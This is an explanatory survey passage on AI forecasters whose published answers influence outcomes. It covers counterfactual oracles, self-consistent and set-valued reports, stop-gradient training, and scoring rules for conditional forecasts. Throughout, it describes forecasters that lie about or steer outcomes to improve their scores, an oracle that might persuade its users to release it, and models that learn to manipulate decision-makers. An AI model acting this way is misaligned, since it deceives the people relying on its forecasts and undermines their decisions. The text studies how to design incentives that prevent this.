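To guard against this, developers first have to decide which report they would call honest. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign has a 30% chance of reaching its target if nobody reads a forecast about it. A published forecast draws attention to the campaign, and people give more readily when they expect it to succeed, so the reaction function is

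f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Reporting the baseline probability, 0.3, raises the campaign's chance to 0.38. The self-consistent report is 0.5, because reporting 0.5 makes the chance 0.5. The system could instead report the range from 0.3 to 0.5. Researchers have proposed each of these as the right kind of answer.

### What the system believes before and after it chooses

It may seem that an honest system should simply report its unconditional credence. But if people will read the answer, that credence depends on what the system expects to say. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that it will report 0.3 and a 25% chance that it will report 0.7. By the law of total probability, its credence that the campaign will succeed is

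0.75 × f(0.3) + 0.25 × f(0.7) = 0.75 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.44.

In general, the unconditional credence is the average of f(p) over the reports the system might give, weighted by how likely it is to give each one. If the answer might go unread, the average also includes the baseline probability.

Suppose the system now decides to report 0.44. Once it is certain of its report, its unconditional credence equals its credence given that report, f(0.44) = 0.464, because conditioning on a certainty changes nothing. So 0.44 is no longer its credence. If it switches to 0.464, its credence moves to 0.478. A report of 0.5 is the only one that still matches the system's credence after the system has settled on it.

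The baseline probability is also conditional. It is the probability of success given that nobody reads the answer. A system that expects readers doesn't believe that condition, so this probability isn't its unconditional credence. The disagreement is therefore about what the system should suppose about its readers.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that has an incentive to report the baseline probability. They make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their design works as follows:

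1. The oracle answers a question. With some small probability, the answer stays hidden from everyone.
2. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. If the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

This is a called-off score whose condition is that nobody reads the answer, so the oracle does best by reporting the baseline probability. Chance decides whether the answer is hidden, and a hidden answer can't influence anyone, so the report can't affect the condition or the scored outcome. The oracle also gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because its reward is already zero by the time anyone reads it.

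Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made baseline profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw them, each company made 70% of its baseline profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. It therefore learned to predict 6 for the company with a baseline profit of 6. When people saw this prediction, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The published predictions were too low by 30% of the baseline profit, and more training would not have helped. The self-consistent prediction for this company is 10.5.

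The design has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the system learns nothing from the other 99. Someone also has to be able to observe the outcome without acting on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors try the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

People also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. Otherwise, the first would have an incentive to predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. Such repeat questions would be hard to prevent with today's forecasting systems, because many of them answer the same questions.

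The incentive also depends on the oracle maximizing only its reward for the current question. In *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the design, a commenter imagines an oracle that gives the same answer to every question until somebody reads it and gives the oracle the maximum reward. The reply is that the design assumes an oracle that doesn't try to increase later rewards.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which people can read every real answer. The system chooses its answer by planning in a model of the world where answers sometimes go unread, so the model has to predict accurately what happens when they do.

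### Does the baseline describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the baseline probability is conditional on nobody reading the answer, a premise every reader knows is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the baseline is the wrong probability for them. A donor who reads that the campaign has a 30% chance should expect 38%.

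However, a false premise doesn't make a conditional forecast false. "If there is a recession, half of these borrowers will default" can be a good forecast even if no recession comes. The same goes for a forecast labeled "if nobody acts on this". Heitzig's objection succeeds against a baseline probability presented as a forecast of what will actually happen.

Readers of a warning often need the baseline. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will prove false because people acted on them. Suppose a dam has a 40% chance of failing this winter if nobody reads a forecast, and that engineers make more repairs when the forecast is worse, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of failure f(p) = 0.4 − 0.6p. Reporting 0.4 lowers the chance of failure to 0.16. The self-consistent report is 0.25, which is accurate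 after the engineers have read it but leaves the dam more likely to fail than a report of 0.4 does.

An evaluator should not score such a warning on what happens after publication. Dams with a reported risk of 40% would fail only 16% of the time, so a system whose warnings prevented failures would look badly overconfident.

### When a self-consistent report exists

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that public predictions in the social sciences can be correct even when people respond to them. Herbert Simon argued the same that year, and both arguments relied on a theorem about continuous functions. The difficulty is that correcting a forecast for its own effect can lead to a regress. The forecaster changes 0.3 to 0.38, people respond to the new number, and the forecast is wrong again. Grunberg and Modigliani recall in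 *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress once led people to think correct public predictions might be impossible in the social sciences.

For a yes-or-no event, a graph of f(p) against p shows why. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the curve is on or above the diagonal f(p) = p at p = 0 and on or below it at p = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the report at that point is self-consistent. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to events with more than two outcomes.

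If the curve jumps, there may be no self-consistent report. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, and the actual chance of a jam is 80% if the report is below 50% and 20% otherwise. Then every report is wrong. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast that makes itself incorrect a self-defeating prophecy.

If the drivers had different thresholds, the actual chance of a jam would fall gradually as the reported chance rose, and the two would be equal at some point. Continuity is therefore a reasonable assumption for a large and varied audience, but less reasonable when a single official will order an evacuation once the forecast reaches 50%.

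Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions about a whole economy, using a model of markets under uncertainty. In this model, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Choosing among several self-consistent reports

Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle reported 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the probability of success would become the number it reported. Its choice would strongly affect whether the startup succeeds, and the question gives it no basis for choosing.

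Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty because people can rely on a report only if it is close to the probability that results from it. All three of the founder's reports meet this standard, so honesty does not determine which to choose. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistency is not all that matters, and suggest that people could limit such a system to questions that have only one self-consistent report, and where that report is desirable.

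Heitzig doesn't object to forecasts that influence people, since people consult them in order to be influenced. The worry is that a system could learn to use any rule for choosing among self-consistent reports to bring about outcomes it favors, such as worlds that are easier to predict. The Brier score already gives the system a reason to avoid the middle report, here 0.8, as with the newspaper's forecast of a bank run.

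### Training that ends at a self-consistent report

Some training methods lead to self-consistent reports without rewarding the system for its influence. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson discuss several of them, drawing on earlier research on performative prediction.

In repeated retraining, a developer publishes forecasts, collects the outcomes, retrains the system to fit them, then repeats the process. If the system reports 0.3 for many campaigns like the one above, 38% of them succeed, so the retrained system reports 0.38. The next versions report 0.428 and then 0.457, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. This method converges from any starting point if changing the report always changes the event's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the report.

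Retraining stops changing the report once it is performatively stable, meaning that no other report would score better on the outcomes that the current report produces. Under a strictly proper rule, f(p) is the best report for the outcomes produced by p, so p is performatively stable exactly when f(p) = p. The comparison holds the outcomes fixed, so a system can't improve its score by making the event more predictable.

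Gradient descent can hold the outcomes fixed in the same way. It adjusts a report in small steps, using the derivative of the loss. For the expected Brier loss, this derivative is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

In the derivative, 2(p − f(p)) is the effect of bringing the report closer to the event's probability, and f′(p)(1 − 2p) is the effect of changing that probability. A stop-gradient makes the software treat f(p) as a constant, which removes the second term. For the campaign at p = 0.3, the derivative is −0.16 with a stop-gradient and +0.08 without one. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the report rises towards 0.5 with a stop-gradient and falls to 0 without one, even though the campaign would then still have a 20% chance.

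Ordinary training on outcomes effectively includes a stop-gradient, since each step only moves the report closer to the outcome that occurred. But as Treutlein and Hudson point out, a system trained with policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, does learn from its influence on the outcome. Training samples different reports and reinforces those that scored well, whether by being accurate or by making the event more predictable. Developers who train forecasters by reinforcement learning on live questions therefore can't rely on the protection of a stop-gradient.

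When several reports are self-consistent, the starting point can determine which one training reaches. In the bank example, the self-consistent reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts from 0.59 and at 0.9 if it starts from 0.61. What happens to the bank therefore depends on an arbitrary detail of training, even though the system is not choosing the outcome that suits it.

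Treutlein and Hudson prefer systems with a stop-gradient because such systems report what they believe and don't optimize which self-consistent report they give. They warn that such a system might still shape outcomes while looking for a report that will come true. In their view, the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

### Training without regard to consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose a design, the Scientist AI, that would separate predicting the effect of an answer from choosing which answer to publish. Developers would train its predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward, penalize or select a version for the effects of its published answers. They therefore could not keep whichever version had the best live score. Outcomes after publication could enter only the dataset of a later training run, as ordinary observations.

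The predictor would still learn what its answers would cause. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that the predictor would be asked during training how likely an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, for many values of q. It has to treat q as imposed from outside, not as evidence about the past. For the campaign, the correct responses are 0.38 for q = 0.3 and 0.5 for q = 0.5. Each of these questions has a single correct answer, even when the event has several self-consistent reports or none.

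A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, would decide what to publish. It would look for an answer q that matches the predictor's probability on the supposition that q is published. If several answers matched, it would choose among them by written criteria that people could audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If none matched, it could publish the answer with the smallest gap, which in the traffic example is 0.5, with a gap of 0.3.

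If developers kept to these rules, training would never directly reward the predictor for making an event happen or for making it easier to predict. The published answers would still influence people, and someone would still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 for the founder's startup, but the design would let others inspect that choice.

It doesn't guarantee accurate answers about hypothetical reports either. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. It is difficult because people can observe the outcome only for the answer that was published. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data.

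Bengio and colleagues also define a formal condition called consequence-invariance, which roughly requires a system to treat two futures alike if its starting assumptions and knowledge of the past give it no reason to distinguish them. In their example, a number starts at 0 and repeatedly moves up or down by 1. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a system could steer the number through its choice of forecast and still always be right.

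Consequence-invariance requires the forecasts on the two sides of 0 to mirror each other. If the system forecasts a 60% chance of an upward move at 3, it must forecast 40% at −3. This prevents it from steering the number towards 5 from both sides, but it could still keep pushing the number back towards 0.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Requiring only that the set contain the probability that results from announcing it is too weak. For the founder, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it but gives her no information.

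Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who hears "0.1 to 0.4" might settle on 0.3 and act on that. If C is the announced set and f(C) is the probability that results from people acting on C, the requirement is

C = the set of all f(C′), where C′ is any part of C.

The set of probabilities contains every probability that can result from people narrowing the answer down, and no others. The parts of C include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. It results in the baseline, so the baseline is always in the set of probabilities.

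Several sets may meet this requirement, and the oracle reports the smallest. A smallest set always exists, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because adding values to C can only add to the probabilities that might result. One can look for it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding any probabilities that could result from the set so far.

For the campaign, suppose that donors respond to the highest value in the announced set, so that f(C) = 0.2 + 0.6 × (highest value in C). The calculation then goes as follows:

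1. The empty set leads to the baseline, so the first set contains only 0.3.
2. Acting on 0.3 leads to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the next set is 0.3 and 0.38.
3. Acting on 0.38 leads to 0.428, which joins the set, and then 0.457 does.

These are the numbers that repeated retraining produced, and they get ever closer to 0.5 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore requires the set to include its limits, which adds 0.5. The set is still a list of separate points, which would be awkward to report. If the answer also has to be an interval, it runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and includes some values, such as 0.35, that no way of narrowing it down would produce.

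Heitzig proves that the answer often has this form. Suppose that f is continuous, higher reports never lower the event's probability, and announcing several values never produces a probability outside the range they would produce individually. Then the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent report that repeated retraining would reach from there. If the forecast has no influence, the interval is a single number.

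The table gives the interval for three of the examples, again assuming that readers respond to the highest value. The bank example did not specify a baseline, so the table uses 0.3.

| Example | Baseline | Self-consistent reports | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Dam | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.4 |
| Bank run | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Heitzig's theorem doesn't cover the dam, where a higher report lowers the risk, but the same procedure stops after two steps. The interval includes the 16% risk that results from announcing the baseline.

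In the bank example, the interval leaves out 0.6 and 0.9, because retraining from 0.3 would never reach them. If the baseline were 0.7, the interval would be 0.7 to 0.9. Heitzig thinks it is right to leave out the other self-consistent reports, since someone who starts from the baseline won't reach them.

In the startup example, the answer depends heavily on the details. Heitzig assumes that the baseline is 0.4 and that wide ranges unsettle the founder, which pulls her chance of success towards that baseline. If the answer need not be an interval, the smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few scattered values up to 0.40, but neither of the optimistic reports.

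Heitzig therefore offers a second version, the smallest set that includes the baseline and every self-consistent report. For the startup, this is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Announcing it would give the startup about a 41% chance, but the founder would learn little from it. The oracle has no discretion under either version, but its designers decide whether the founder hears about the optimistic reports.

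### Why ranges are hard to score

An outcome is either 0 or 1, so it can't show directly whether "0.3 to 0.5" was the right range. An evaluator could average the Brier losses of the two ends, which would give the range a loss of 0.37 if the event happened and 0.17 if it did not. But a report of 0.4 would have losses of 0.36 and 0.16, so any system would do better to report 0.4, however unsure it was. If the evaluator instead scored a range by its distance from the outcome, "anywhere from 0 to 1" would always get a perfect score.

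To remain strictly proper for single numbers, a rule must give every system with a definite credence a lower expected loss for reporting that credence than for reporting any range. If the rule is continuous, like the Brier score, then for each range some single number must have a lower loss whether or not the event happens, so no system would have a reason to report a range. Heitzig cites earlier work by Seidenfeld and others on the difficulty of scoring sets of probabilities.

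Heitzig instead has a predictor estimate, for each possible set C, the single probability f(C) that would result from announcing C. A fixed procedure then calculates the range from those estimates. The evaluator scores only the estimate for the announced set, using the logarithmic score, and training must not adjust the predictor according to which range the procedure selects. This restores a strictly proper score for each estimate, but only if its set is announced. The range also depends on estimates for many sets that the oracle never announces, and Heitzig leaves open how to make those accurate.

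## Forecasts conditional on how people respond

A published number or range has to allow for how people will respond to it. Alternatively, people can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, the engineers responsible for a dam could ask how likely it is to fail if they repair it and how likely if they don't, then use both numbers to decide whether to repair it.

### Where only a conditional forecast can be right

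Boeken and colleagues illustrate the idea with Covid-19. Suppose policymakers introduce social distancing only if the forecast probability of many new cases is above 50%, and there will certainly be few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is right. One group of researchers forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland avoided this problem by looking only a short way ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

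A conditional forecaster can instead report a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policymakers introduce distancing because it makes many cases less likely, and few cases follow, as forecast. The 100% forecast was also right, although nobody will observe what would have happened without distancing.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only by changing the policy. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance, and it can fail in two ways.

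The forecast may influence the outcome by another route. If a frightening forecast keeps people at home even when the government does nothing, the probability of many cases without distancing again depends on the forecast. More detailed conditions, such as how much people go out, would help. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant without saying what they would order. A prediction that the diner won't enjoy the meal could lead them to order something cheap.

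The response may also share a cause with the outcome, such as the severity of an outbreak. Suppose half of all outbreaks are severe, and officials can tell which. With distancing, 60% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones lead to many cases. If an alarming forecast makes officials impose distancing in every outbreak, 40% of the outbreaks with distancing lead to many cases. If a reassuring forecast makes them impose it only in severe outbreaks, the figure is 60%. The probability of many cases given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast has no direct effect on the disease.

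Boeken and colleagues prove that these are the only obstacles if all one knows is which factors influence which. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the causal structure rules out both kinds of link. Otherwise one may still exist, just as a self-consistent report often does.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Conditional forecasts can also help when a correct unconditional forecast exists, because a correct forecast can lead people to make bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only the patients whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But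 fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited from it.

Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors and half have slow-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors and 70% of those with slow-growing tumors survived for six months. Without treatment, survival falls to 20% for fast-growing tumors and stays at 70% for slow-growing ones. A model trained on the old records predicts 40% and 70%. After the change in treatment, developers retrain it, and it predicts 20% and 70%. Both new forecasts are correct, and the model's average Brier loss has fallen from 0.225 to 0.185 because early death has become easier to predict.

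Medical researchers often judge such models by how well they rank patients, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, that chance rises from 65% to 75%, even without retraining. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that models could do harm and still rank patients at least as well as before, even without extreme treatment effects. Conversely, if doctors use a model to direct an effective treatment to high-risk patients, fewer of them die and the model's ranking gets worse, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

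Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model is calibrated on historical records and stays calibrated, without retraining, after doctors start using it. Its prediction for each group of patients was right both times, so the outcomes in each group did not change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model was useless for treatment decisions, because the doctors either treated everyone as before or changed treatment only where it made no difference. The proof covers a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one.

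They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumors, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones. Anyone could see from those numbers whom to treat.

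### Why accuracy scores still reward lies

Conditional forecasts are useful only if the forecaster has a reason to report them honestly. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) in which an event has a probability of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. Suppose the event is a company meeting its sales target, and the actions are a television campaign (0.5) and an online campaign (0.25). The company will run whichever campaign has the higher forecast, so it can score only that campaign's forecast.

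If the forecaster is honest, the company runs the television campaign, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for television and 0.25 for online, the company runs the online campaign, and the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the company's chance of meeting its target. The company will never discover the lie, because it can check only the online forecast, which is correct.

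The logarithmic score has the same problem, with an expected loss of 0.69 for the honest report and 0.56 for the lie. Both are called-off scores, which are strictly proper only if the report doesn't affect the condition, and here the report determines which condition comes true.

In a higher-stakes example from Hudson, a patient in intensive care has a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the patient doesn't get it, and the expected loss is 0.09.

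Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the forecaster is honest about the chosen action and that the decision-maker chooses the best action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces the failure to how outcomes are observed. When the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only what happens next, the forecaster's report determines which action's outcome can be scored.

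If the decision-maker uses some other rule, the forecaster may be dishonest even about the chosen action. Suppose the online campaign is cheaper, and the company will run it if its forecast is at least 0.35. Honest forecasts still lead to the television campaign and a loss of 0.25. Reporting 0.35 for the online campaign adds an error of 0.01 to the 0.1875 due to its unpredictability, for a total loss of about 0.20. The forecaster therefore does better by exaggerating, even though the company will run the online campaign and check the exaggerated number against the result.

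Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem affects any scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy question can beat a correct forecast of a hard one. For every such rule, there is some way of choosing actions that makes it best for the forecaster to misreport the outcome's probability under the chosen action, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice. Making the choice partly random isn't enough to prevent this. The evaluator therefore has to know more about how people will choose, or change what the forecaster gains from their choice.

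### Paying by results

The company could give the forecaster a share in its success, as Oesterheld and Conitzer propose in *Decision Scoring Rules*. If a share pays 1 when the company meets its target and nothing otherwise, it is worth 0.5 on average to an honest forecaster and 0.25 to one whose lie leads the company to choose the online campaign.

To obtain a probability as well, the company can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose the price of a further small fraction of a share equals the amount the forecaster already owns. The forecaster keeps buying until the price reaches the value of a share. With y equal to 1 if the company meets its target and 0 otherwise, a forecaster who buys an amount q receives

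qy − q²/2.

If the probability of success is p, the expected payment is qp − q²/2. It is highest at q = p, so the amount bought reveals the forecaster's credence. This maximum, p²/2, increases with p, so the forecaster also wants the company to choose the campaign more likely to succeed. Damani and colleagues' reward for stated confidence, y − (q − y)², is exactly twice this payment. A model that chooses an answer and then states its confidence is in the same position as a forecaster who chooses an action and predicts the result.

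Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this method can reveal only the best action and its expected utility, which is how good its result will be for the decision-maker on average. The expected utility determines the outcome probabilities only when there are two possible outcomes. A company that wants separate probabilities for low, medium and high sales can't reward accuracy about all three without sometimes giving the forecaster a reason to recommend a worse but more predictable campaign.

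Boeken and colleagues describe an exception. If the company knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount, it can add an accuracy bonus that never exceeds that amount. The two campaigns differ by 0.25 in expected utility, so a bonus of at most 0.2 could not make recommending the wrong one worthwhile.

The main difficulty is measuring how good the result was, which is easy for sales but hard for a change in the law. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what decision-makers value or their ability to report it.

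### Choosing at random

Another remedy is to choose the action partly at random and adjust the score for how likely each action was. Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It then divides the forecaster's loss by the probability of the campaign it ran. The expected loss is

0.9 × (television loss / 0.9) + 0.1 × (online loss / 0.1) = television loss + online loss.

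The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing the choice. Honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875, or about 0.44. Reporting 0.2 for television raises this to about 0.53. The forecaster has a reason to be honest about every action, including those the company probably won't take.

However, the company has to run the worse campaign one time in ten. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), show that strict honesty about every action requires giving every action some chance of being taken. A hospital could not withhold lifesaving care from one patient in ten to keep its forecaster honest. Making the bad action rarer doesn't solve the problem. If the company took an action one time in a thousand, it would have to multiply the loss on that action's forecast by a thousand, and training an AI system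 on such scores would take a great deal of data. The company also has to know the probability with which it takes each action, which a person deciding case by case usually doesn't.

### Scoring only the error

The lie about the television campaign pays because the online campaign is less unpredictable. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose estimating the forecast's error separately and scoring only that. This requires several similar cases with the same forecast. If people take an action in n cases, the event occurs in a share s of them and the forecast was r, the estimate for the Brier score is

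estimated error = (s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for chance, because even a correct forecast will differ somewhat from the observed share. Suppose 20 branches run the online campaign with a forecast of 0.25, and six of them meet their targets. The observed share is 0.3, and the estimated error is 0.0025 − 0.0111, or about −0.009. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates for a correct forecast average zero.

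Since this is true however unpredictable the event is, the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards easy questions. The method also works for unconditional forecasts that influence their outcomes, as long as a correct forecast exists. In the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, all three self-consistent reports would have an expected loss of zero, so the score would no longer favor reporting that a run is certain.

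But a forecaster with no reason to lie can still be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Reporting 0.2 for television and 0.25 for online also gives an expected loss of zero, because the company runs only the online campaign and that forecast is correct. The company could still choose the wrong campaign.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson solves this by asking two forecasters and scoring each against the other. Each forecaster's loss is its own Brier loss minus the other's, so one gains exactly what the other loses. An action with a more predictable outcome lowers both Brier losses equally, which leaves the difference unchanged.

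Suppose both forecasters tell the lie from the example, reporting 0.2 for television and 0.25 for online. The company runs the online campaign, and their expected losses are equal. If one of them instead gives the honest forecast of 0.5 for television, the company runs the television campaign, because in Hudson's main version the decision-maker believes the more favorable forecast for each action. The honest forecaster then has an expected loss of 0.25 and the other 0.34, so the honest forecaster wins by 0.09 on average. A forecaster who exaggerates also loses. If one claims 0.7 for the online campaign and the company runs it, a rival who reported 0.25 wins by about 0.20 on average.

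Hudson proves that when neither forecaster can do better by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. The decision-maker can also average the two forecasts, if its preferences meet a standard condition that expected utility satisfies, or it can pick one forecaster at random to believe. The rule doesn't require a measure of utility, because the decision-maker can choose by looking at the forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one work.

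Forecasters have no reason to lie about actions that nobody takes, but they may still be wrong about them. A decision-maker who also wants those forecasts can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, without ever taking a terrible one. If the list of actions is long, the decision-maker can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half would lead to the better result, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

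The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If they have different information, a forecaster can again have an incentive to lie. Suppose one forecaster knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both campaigns, and the company averages the forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 0.5 for television and 0.375 for online, so the company runs the television campaign and the two forecasters tie. If the informed forecaster instead reports 0.2 for television, that average falls to 0.35, so the company runs the online campaign and the informed forecaster wins by 0.0625.

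A developer could give the forecasters the same beliefs by using two copies of one model. But if a copy expects the other to repeat its lie, it expects a difference of zero whatever it reports. The proof works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately accounted for how forecasts changed the simulated decision-maker's choice. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate because the model learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions increased and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

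In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behavior faster than training that ignored the forecasts' influence. These results show that the incentive works in training, at least when the forecasters have nearly the same information, but they are weaker evidence about language models forecasting real events.

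If the decision-maker can measure utility, two forecasters can also divide the work. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one expert recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility, while the other predicts the action's outcome and receives a Brier score. The second expert can't influence the choice, so it has no reason to lie, even if the two know different things. Which design is better depends partly on whether it is easier to judge one outcome afterward or to compare whole sets of forecasts beforehand.

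Comparing forecasts becomes hard when there are many possible outcomes. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, extend the competition to the choice of which outcomes to distinguish. In their example, a company is deciding whether to replace its software. With four possible outcomes, from "exceeds target" to "major failure", the old software has an expected utility of 7.6 and the new software 7.45. If the forecast merges minor and major failures, and the company treats them as equally likely, the figures become 7.1 and 7.8, and the company wrongly chooses the new software.

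One forecaster proposes a simple set of outcomes, and a second may divide them further. If the division changes the decision, the second gains and the first loses. The first therefore does best by proposing the simplest set for which no further division would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues used this method to have language models choose a few tests that let a weaker model judge which of two pieces of code was better. The theory still assumes that the forecasters have the same beliefs.

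The table compares the four main remedies.

| Remedy | Main requirement | Forecast for the chosen action | Forecasts for other actions | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying by results | A measure of utility | Honest about expected utility | Not rewarded | Yes |
| Random choice, adjusted scores | Some chance of every action, with known probabilities | Honest | Honest | Usually |
| Scoring only the error | Several cases with the same forecast | Honest | No reason to lie or to be honest | Not guaranteed |
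| Two competing forecasters | Shared beliefs and no collusion | Honest | No reason to lie | Yes |

### What an action indicates and what it causes

These remedies reward honest forecasts, but an honest conditional forecast may still answer the wrong question, as can happen in conditional prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the market cancels the trades if the condition is not met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies by comparing the prices for different conditions, a system he calls futarchy.

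*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* objects that prices in conditional prediction markets estimate P(Y|A), not the effect of doing A. People with high levels of vitamin D are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. So even a trader who thinks vitamin D does nothing should pay less for a contract on someone's death if it is conditional on that person having a high level.

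*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the price of a nuclear attack on the United States, conditional on Hillary Clinton becoming president, is 1/3. Both the election result and the attack depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power in North Korea. The price correctly reflects that connection, but voters can't use it to learn what electing Clinton would cause.

The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a board is deciding whether to fire its chief executive, and there is a 20% chance that it has bad news nobody else knows about. With bad news, profits have an 80% chance of falling if the executive stays and 70% if the board fires them. Without it, the chances are 20% and 10%. Firing the executive therefore always lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. But the board fires executives 90% of the time when it has bad news and 10% of the time when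 it doesn't. The probability that profits fall is then

0.134/0.26 = 0.52 if the board fires the executive,
0.16/0.74 = 0.22 if the executive stays.

A market that priced both contracts correctly would make firing the executive look disastrous. An AI system trained on records of similar boards would learn the same two numbers. A called-off score would reward it for reporting them.

If the board promised to follow the market prices, its private news would no longer affect the decision, but the traders' information still would. A contract conditional on firing the executive counts only if the final prices favor firing, which is more likely if other traders have good news about the effect of firing. A trader should allow for this, so the price still isn't a pure estimate of that effect. The traders also face the incentive that Othman and Sandholm identified, because someone who pushes down the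 price of the better action loses nothing if the market later cancels those trades.

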